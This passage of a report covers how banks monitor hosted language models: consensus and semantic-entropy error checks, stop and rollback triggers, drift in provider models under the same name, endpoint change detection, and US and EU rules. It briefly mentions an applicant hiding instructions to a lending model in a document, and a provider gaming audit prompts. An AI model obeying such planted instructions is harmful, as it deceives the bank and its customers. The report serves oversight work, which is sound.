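Gao judges the first two settings by a stricter standard than many operators need. The study required monitors to catch at least 80% at both limits, but Gao doesn't present that figure as universal. If the monitor for high-stakes messages performed as well on the bank's faults, it would raise about 980 alarms a month, of which 33% would be correct. That is within the capacity of 1,000 reviews, and the monitor would catch 321 faults, compared with 300 at the high threshold in the earlier example. But the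 0.7% false-alarm rate is based on about two alarms in 300 sound messages, so the true rate could be above 2%. The bank would need to calibrate the monitor on its own cases before relying on it.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Customers of hosted models generally can't read activations, but they can ask the same question several times and escalate the case if the answers differ, as in IBM's multi-run consensus. This catches errors that vary from run to run. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, the model is always right on 900 and gives the same wrong answer every time on 40. On each of the other 60, it gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. For those 60, the chance that three runs agree is 0.5³ + 0.5³, or 25%, and half of those agreements are wrong.

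| Matching answers required | Cases escalated | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 30 | 55 |
| 3 | 45 | about 47 |
| 5 | 56 | 42 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 |

Three runs escalate few cases and remove about a third of the errors, but no number of runs can catch the 40. The runs must also be able to differ. A bank that uses deterministic serving at temperature 0 would get the same answer every time, so it must vary the random draws for this check.

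Comparing free text word for word would escalate many harmless rewordings. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. Three of its four authors had introduced the idea in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it into the version that later studies usually test. The method draws several answers, ten in their main tests, and groups two answers together if each implies the other. In its simpler form, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

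H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It can raise false alarms over detail, as in one example where it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors and warned that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

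Later tests confirm that limit. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so agreement between samples may become less useful as models improve.

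*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time, barely better than the 52% without this requirement. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were unusually difficult, but newer models may behave the same way on a bank's hardest cases. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that a stable preference for particular wrong answers could account for 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong answers to the science questions, so taking more samples would only repeat that preference.

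A different model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But agreement between two models doesn't prove that an answer is right either. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance.

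Another approach is to challenge a unanimous answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found that 100 of 746 unanimous answers to medical exam questions (13.4%) were wrong. They retrieved evidence against each answer and asked the model again. Across their tests, the model abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. By also checking whether the stated reasons supported each other, they could accept 55% of the unanimous answers with an error rate of 9.0%. The other 45% would go to a person, which is a lot of work for a modest improvement. The method's statistical guarantee was only that the error rate would stay below 15%, which was already true without the method.

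Semantic entropy works less well on long answers, where one fabricated claim often leads to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that the average semantic entropy score was 28% to 34% lower for these later fabrications than for the first, though there were nearly four times as many of them. The tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters. If any claim in a long report is flagged, the whole report should go to a reviewer.

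In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.60, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.82. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets and found that results varied with the task and the model. It also found that gathering the evidence, such as extra answers, often took more resources than any other step. A bank should therefore use disagreement to find unstable answers and rely on other evidence to find other errors. For example, if the model misreads the same line of a filing every time, comparing its figure with the filing will reveal the error on the first run.

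### Stopping or rolling back the whole system

An alarm about one answer rarely justifies stopping the system, because the bank's monitor raises about 81 alarms a day when nothing unusual is happening. The trigger for stopping the whole system should therefore be a change in the rate of faults, or a single event so serious that the bank can't risk another.

The number of alarms is a poor measure of that change because most alarms are false. If the share of faulty answers doubled from 0.5% to 1%, daily alarms would rise only from 81 to 96, which is within normal daily variation. The number of faults that reviewers confirm would double from 15 to 30, assuming they recognise every flagged fault. If the bank stopped the system whenever reviewers confirmed at least 27 faults from one day's traffic, there would be about one needless stop a year, and the bank would detect the doubling on the first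 day about three times in four. This works only if reviewers keep up, because a five-day backlog delays the warning by five days.

A backlog of cases can itself trigger a response. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait. If the workload exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Raising the threshold for sending cases to a person would also shorten the queue, but more faults would be missed.

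For the most serious events, one confirmed case should be enough to prompt action. If an agent releases a payment without the required approval, the bank should block further payments before it investigates, and it may also have to report the incident by a regulator's deadline. The same framework gives reviewers the authority to stop agents, reverse their actions or switch to manual work. Without that authority, a reviewer who finds the same serious fault in ten cases can only reject them one by one.

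A rollback helps if a recent change caused the faults and the bank still has the earlier version. If customers have started asking questions that neither version handles well, the bank needs to send those questions to people. Replaying some of the faulty cases on the earlier version can show which of these to do, but the bank should stop any harmful actions while it runs that test.

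## How long an audit of a provider's model stays valid

An audit of a hosted model can become outdated when the provider changes or retires the model. If an auditor tests the model for bias in September and a bank relies on the report for a year, the report may no longer describe the model the bank is using. The bank's ability to roll back a faulty change also depends on the provider, because it lasts only as long as the provider keeps the earlier version available.

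Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias audit at three dates over 13 months. The direction of the main bias stayed the same, but its size and form changed, and most of the audited models became unavailable. The study gives good reason to repeat an audit whenever a provider replaces a model. Its evidence that a model changed while keeping the same name is weaker, so customers need their own way to detect such changes.

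### The same audit at three dates

Facchini prompted each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between prompts. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three ranked lower (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 founder profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

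The first run, on September 14, 2025, covered four models. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Mistral and Google had discontinued their models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. For the second run, Facchini tested the successors to these three models and added a model from Anthropic. A third run, in October 2026, used six pitches from different industries and brought the total to 248,400 calls.

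Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In the October run, the effect was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to follow over time. Facchini doesn't call it unfair, since a degree may be relevant to an investor.

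The table shows how much more an elite founder received on average. The figure in brackets is Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Model in September 2025 | Elite advantage | Model in September 2026 | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-4.1, same name | €12,966 (0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 (0.47) | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (0.34) |
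| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 (0.51) |

The two measures often change in opposite directions. Mistral's gap in euros fell slightly, but its d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew by almost half while d fell. An auditor who reported only one measure could call the same successor better or worse than the model it replaced, depending on which measure they chose.

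DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The old model's funding rate was 7 percentage points higher for elite founders than for others, and the new model's was 33 points higher. Among founders who received funding, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit that looked only at the amounts paid to funded founders would have shown a large improvement.

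The overall pattern of effects differed between old and new models in all four pairs, but only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. The study also covers only one kind of decision and used no system prompt (the standing instructions a bank would normally add). It can't show how fast an audit of a lending assistant would go out of date.

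### What changed under GPT-4.1's name

Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in both years, and the saved prompt files are byte-for-byte identical. The elite advantage shrank by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names over White American ones (d = 0.30) disappeared. Tested jointly, all nine measured effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005).

No single effect passed the stricter test, which treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the independent units. But for the elite advantage, that test could reliably detect only a change in d of at least 0.18, and the observed change was 0.10. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that the advantage stayed the same.

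Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the change. When Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 run five weeks later, the elite advantage had barely moved (0.38), which suggests the drop over the year was real. Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks under the same name and settings. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, though that change was not significant after correction. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, which is too few repeats to estimate how much each model normally varies.

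The elite advantage varied more between pitches than over the year. In the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for some pitches as for others, while GPT-4.1's changed 1.3-fold over the year. Facchini always ran the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation between pitches could reflect change during the run. Still, if a bank audits a model with one test case, the resulting figure may not apply to its other cases even on the first day.

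### Why a result can expire while the bias persists

Facchini distinguishes two causes of drift at the provider. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it serves it. For example, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged parameters. In product drift, the provider removes the model or uses its name for a different one. For example, since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who sees only the answers can't tell the two causes apart, and Facchini doesn't know which one affected GPT-4.1.

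According to the theory of evidence anchoring, an audit result's validity after such changes depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation relying on the audit controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, perhaps because all the models learned from similar records of past investments. It is therefore likely to continue when OpenAI replaces the audited model, but an audit figure such as €16,950 will no longer apply because it describes one model on one date.

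An auditor can deal with this by testing successive models from several providers and reporting what they have in common, or the organisation can gain control of the model, for instance by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Findings about a class of models stay valid longer but are less specific. All the models in the table favoured elite founders, but the advantage ranged from about €13,000 to €75,000, and a bank with a limit on acceptable bias needs to know the amount. The theory also needs an independent test, because Facchini developed it after collecting the data from the first two dates.

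### Notice periods

To find out how much warning customers get, Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI.

| Provider or host | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
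| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The providers made these promises in documentation they can edit at any time, and none of the public contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model, but published the list so that others can check it.

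These notice periods cover only retirements. OpenAI's documentation says the company changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but it doesn't give dates for these changes.

### Pinning, logging and documenting the test

Facchini recommends that customers pin a model version, log which model answered each request, re-audit when the model changes, and document the test set-up.

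Pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of an alias, which is a general name that the provider points at newer models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Pinning prevents this kind of replacement, but Facchini had pinned GPT-4.1 and its results still changed. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about pinned versions, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

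The access route also matters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. A bank that uses Azure should therefore have the models audited there.

Logging the model name returned with each reply records which model the provider claimed to serve. Facchini's software didn't log the name in 2025, so only the program code shows that the first GPT-4.1 answers came from that model. Even a logged name is only the provider's claim, and Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while its name stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that a reply came from the version described in its safety report. The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash, so technical obstacles don't explain why other providers lack such a check.

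Documenting the set-up lets an auditor rule out the test itself as the cause of a difference. Facchini's files from 2025 include a second version of the prompt, which limited investments to between €10,000 and €1,000,000. Only the saved copies of what the software sent show that it never used this version. The record should also include the rules for reading answers. In the October run, 162 of Claude's replies broke the required format, and this happened more often for founders with minority names. Discarding those replies would have biased the result.

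### Yearly audits and audits after a change

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year. The one-year limit is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the audit's date. But a hosted model can be shut down before its audit expires. Under such a rule, an audit of GPT-4.1 from September 14, 2026 would remain valid for eight months after the model's planned shutdown on January 14, 2027.

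Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly, which gives some idea of how often hosted models change. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 42% chance, or e^(−0.86), of going a year without one. Rates by company ranged from 2.2 a year at the host Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where combined tracking covered 6.9 years. They flagged only large shifts, so the true rates are probably higher.

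If a model changes substantially about once a year, auditing after each large change would cost roughly as much as auditing every year, and each audit would come when it was needed. But somebody has to notice the change. An employer who waited for OpenAI's announcement would have re-audited GPT-4.1 in October 2026, although its results were already different in September. The safest rule is to re-audit after any announced or detected change, and after a year at the latest.

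Some changes don't need a full audit. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers should completely re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its capabilities or refusals, update its documentation after a smaller measured drift, and publicly disclose a new component, such as a safety classifier or routing rule. Their thresholds are only illustrative. Facchini also wants providers to be required to announce changes, because the EU's AI Act appears to set no notice period for them.

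### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A customer can detect an unannounced change by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The paper compared versions that were openly different, so its results show how an update can change a model's behavior but are not evidence that a pinned model had changed.

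Accuracy scores miss changes that leave the number of correct answers the same. A two-sample test compares all the answers instead. Suppose a model asked to pick a letter chose A in 40 of 50 replies last month and 25 of 50 today. In a permutation test, the customer pools the 100 replies, shuffles them into two groups of 50 many times, and counts how often the number of A replies differs between the groups by at least 15. That happens in fewer than one shuffle in 200, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

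Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this to longer text. If S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, the distance between sets A and B is

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B)

D is close to 0 when replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do. With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints answered differently from the model Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1, but hourly checks at that price would be expensive.

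Newer methods are much cheaper. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling changed models from unchanged ones and the yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the customer needs | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text and correct answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
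| Border inputs | The first word of each reply | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Model equality testing scores poorly here because many of the changes were tiny, such as one extra training step. The border-input figure comes from a later test with more models and a wider range of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, tiny rounding differences decide which token appears, so repeated requests return both. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie and leaves only one. The method sends five such prompts three times each. With an even tie, one prompt gives three identical replies by chance 25% of the time, but all five prompts do so only 0.1% of the time.

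The researchers watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's changelog entry for redirecting a Mistral model's name to a different model. The researchers found border inputs on about three-quarters of the endpoints they tried. Their method is hard to use where a provider hides the model's reasoning or, as with Claude Fable 5.1, doesn't accept a temperature setting.

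An hourly test at 5% significance would raise about 438 false alarms a year. To address this, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, accumulate evidence across checks before declaring a change. Each check uses 800 short requests. In their trials, the first check after a change of model family, model version, serving software or numerical precision detected it, but detecting a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks. In live use, the system flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

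A customer who buys access through a reseller may want to know whether the reseller is serving the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that prompts the reseller's model and a trusted copy to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they tend to pick. The paper reports high detection rates across 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, using 250 requests that cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, a changed system prompt or setting can also trigger the alarm. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires full access to a reference copy of the model, so it can't be used for closed models.

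Passing an audit is weak evidence because a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and treat them specially. The result also covers only the prompts that the customer sent, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out in its tests of resellers. Customers should also read their contracts before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

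### From an alarm to a new audit

These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether the audited property has changed. A single step of extra training can set off an alarm but will rarely change which applicants the model funds. If a bank commissioned a full audit after every alarm, it would spend most of the money on harmless changes. It can first rerun part of the original audit with the same prompts and scoring rules.

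A rerun of the audit should keep each measured effect separate. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a bias halved between June and August under a pinned model name, while another did not change. A single summary score could have hidden this change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that harmful training shifted particular traits without changing the overall score.

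Kaplan's experiments are also a reason to test with the reasoning setting that the bank uses. After training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, a small Qwen model that reasoned first still answered like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If a bank turned reasoning off after an audit to save money, it could expose a fault that the audit had missed.

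Kaplan recommends two steps before relying on a rerun: comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and working out the smallest shift the test can detect. The bank also has to decide in advance how much change it will accept. In Facchini's data, with a tolerance of 0.20 in d and each call counted as independent, the bank could have kept using the 2025 finding on elite universities for GPT-4.1, but not the one on French names. With a tolerance of 0.10, it couldn't have kept using any of the nine findings.

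## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Three recent texts deal with monitoring: guidance from US bank regulators, a report from the US standards agency NIST, and the EU's AI Act. None of them specifies an error rate or consistency score at which an organisation must act, so a bank that reruns an audit after a model changes has to decide for itself how much change to accept. Only the AI Act creates legal duties to respond when monitoring finds a problem, and the organisation still has to judge whether the problem is serious enough to require a response.

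| Text | Binding? | Whom it covers | Who chooses the metric | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US, April 2026) | No | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, for models other than generative and agentic AI | The bank | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model |
| NIST AI 800-4 (US, March 2026) | No | Nobody in particular | Nobody, since it only describes problems | None |
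| AI Act (EU) | Yes | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Mostly the provider | Correct the system, suspend its use, report serious incidents |

To illustrate the differences, suppose a bank's lending system wrongly assesses 2% of sampled applications in January and February and 6% in March.

### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a model's output will lead to losses or bad decisions. It called for a review of each model at least once a year. Khatchadourian and Franco cited it to support their controls in the IBM finance study. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The new guidance is usually called SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Revised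 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on its output. A model that helps approve a large loan portfolio is more material than one that forecasts demand for office supplies. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

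To validate a model, the bank examines its design and assumptions, compares its outputs with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change. The comparison, called outcomes analysis, would show whether borrowers repaid as the model predicted. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank needs a model urgently, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

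If the lending system were a conventional statistical model, the bank would compare the 6% error rate with a threshold it had set itself. If the rate exceeded that threshold, recalibrating or rebuilding the model "may be warranted", as might an overlay (a manual adjustment to the output). The guidance doesn't tell the bank to stop using the model or report the problem to anyone. It also no longer includes a yearly review, and the timing of validation now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes.

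The agencies write that they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A joint rule on such practices followed on August 27, and the OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to focus on the most significant risks. A rise in errors from 2% to 6% would therefore probably not lead to action by itself, unless the errors broke a law such as the ban on discrimination in lending.

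### What the exclusion leaves open

SR 26-2 doesn't apply to a lending system built on a language model. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own governance.

Some systems combine a model that the guidance covers with one that it does not. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's letters and labels their income as stable or unstable, and a statistical model uses the label to calculate a credit score. The guidance covers only the second model, even though a wrong label changes the score. Under SR 26-2, the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, so a bank that follows the guidance has good reason to monitor the labels anyway.

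The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, there is no clear sign that they have.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own with a framework for its examiners, published on November 4 in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework covers ordinary AI, and the new name in the title follows a recent executive order. The OCC advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of failure and by how much it can do without a person, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

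*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a bank may set its monitoring metrics, thresholds and escalation rules to suit the system's consequences, autonomy and expected variability. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This is sensible, since the faults at Anthropic did not show up in averages. But the framework sets no requirements for banks, so a bank with no threshold for its lending system would not violate it.

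*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators had been asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

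### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), surveys what people find difficult about monitoring. It does not provide a technical standard to fill the gap. A NIST centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring, shown here with an example of each for the lending system.

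| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The error rate rises from 2% to 6% |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | One group of servers keeps timing out |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and its output of high quality? | Staff approve recommendations they don't understand |
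| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | An applicant hides instructions to the model in a document |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refusal letters omit the reasons that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Many banks use the same model and refuse the same people |

The categories help identify omissions. For example, a bank that tracks only its error rate covers the first row and may miss the other five.

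Rao and colleagues include drift detection and logging across distributed infrastructure in their list of unsolved problems. For a single loan decision, the bank may hold the application, a cloud company may hold the server records, and the model's provider may hold any record of configuration changes. No single organisation can then trace a rise in errors to its cause, and contracts and privacy law may also prevent the three from combining their records.

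Monitoring also needs ground truth, the correct answers against which to score the system. The bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In the meantime it depends on reviewers or an LLM judge. One workshop participant asked how human labelling should work alongside a model that acts as judge, and a paper in the review warned that people may not keep up with a system's speed and complexity. Another participant complained that almost nobody records the uncertainty in monitoring results. The bank's 6%, for example, means little without the number of applications in the sample.

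Participants also asked what to do after an alarm. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". NIST records this as a gap but doesn't propose a plan. The report isn't binding and sets no thresholds or deadlines. The comments in it are good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but they are anonymous and come from people who chose to attend, so they don't show how often these problems lead to harm.

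### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals or screen job applicants, but not an assistant that summarises company filings for analysts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds a lending system around a hosted model and uses it under its own name is both. The duties can also apply to a US bank if its system's output is used in the EU and affects people there.

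Under Article 72, a provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still complies with the Act. If it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

The provider chooses most of the metrics. It has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires it to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. In the example, the bank would have to choose an acceptable error rate before testing the lending system. The March figure would be strong evidence that the system no longer performs as declared if the bank had chosen 3%, but would be within the limit if it had chosen 8%. An authority could still dispute whether 8% was appropriate.

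The EU AI Act required the European Commission to adopt a template for the monitoring plan by February 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the binding template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom. The binding template probably would not have set error limits either, since it was meant to list the elements of a plan.

Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use of the system. This is the clearest instruction in the three texts, but the deployer has to judge whether a risk is serious enough for it to apply. EU product law defines such a risk as harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's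 purpose. The bank would have to suspend the system if the extra errors in March were refusals of applicants from one ethnic group, but it might not have to if they were small mistakes in the size of approved loans.

An exemption also gives banks back some of the choice, by letting them fulfil the duty to monitor through the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank should assume that the duty to suspend still applies.

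The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for year-on-year comparisons like Facchini's. The logs must help to identify risks, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify that they must contain the full prompt and output, so a log that meets the requirement can still be useless for replay.

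Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than the deadlines the article sets.

| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware of it |
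|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement across several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The reporting deadlines are the only firm numbers in the three texts on how quickly an organisation must respond. But they run from when someone notices the incident, not from when it starts. Anthropic's routing error was live for 30 days. A provider whose monitoring took that long to find a serious fault could still report on time, so the deadlines give providers no incentive to detect faults early. That is left to Article 72, which sets no limit on how long a fault may go unnoticed.

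Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A bank that wants to roll back quickly should first save the faulty configuration and its logs. If the bank uses a hosted model, it can save only its own part of the system, and the company hosting it may have changed or withdrawn the rest by the time an authority asks.

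The Act originally applied these duties to lending and hiring systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they agreed on August 2, 2028. The agreement changes the law only after both institutions adopt it and the EU publishes it, so a bank should confirm the date in the current consolidated text. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

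### Whether regulators should set thresholds

One reason to leave thresholds to organisations is that the same error rate can have very different consequences. A rate of 4% may be tolerable in drafts that an analyst corrects, but not in mortgage refusals. SR 26-2 similarly notes that a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks.

Another reason is the speed of change. In June 2026, the American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argued that regulators had excluded generative AI because it was evolving too rapidly for a fixed framework. One of the papers that NIST reviewed similarly warned that today's standards are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. This is a good objection to an official benchmark or a required consistency score, but a weaker one to making a bank choose its own limit, which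 it can revise when the technology changes.

Regulators also have little evidence on which to base a number. Khatchadourian, for example, dropped the minimums proposed for financial agents within months.

A numerical limit can also be less strict than it looks, because its effect depends on how many cases a firm checks. Suppose a regulator required banks to investigate whenever more than 4% of sampled loan assessments were wrong. One bank checks 100 applications a month and another checks 1,000. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the first bank's sample will stay within the limit in 28% of months, and the second bank's in less than 1%. If the rate stays at 2%, the first bank will still get a false alarm in about one month in 20, and the second almost never will.

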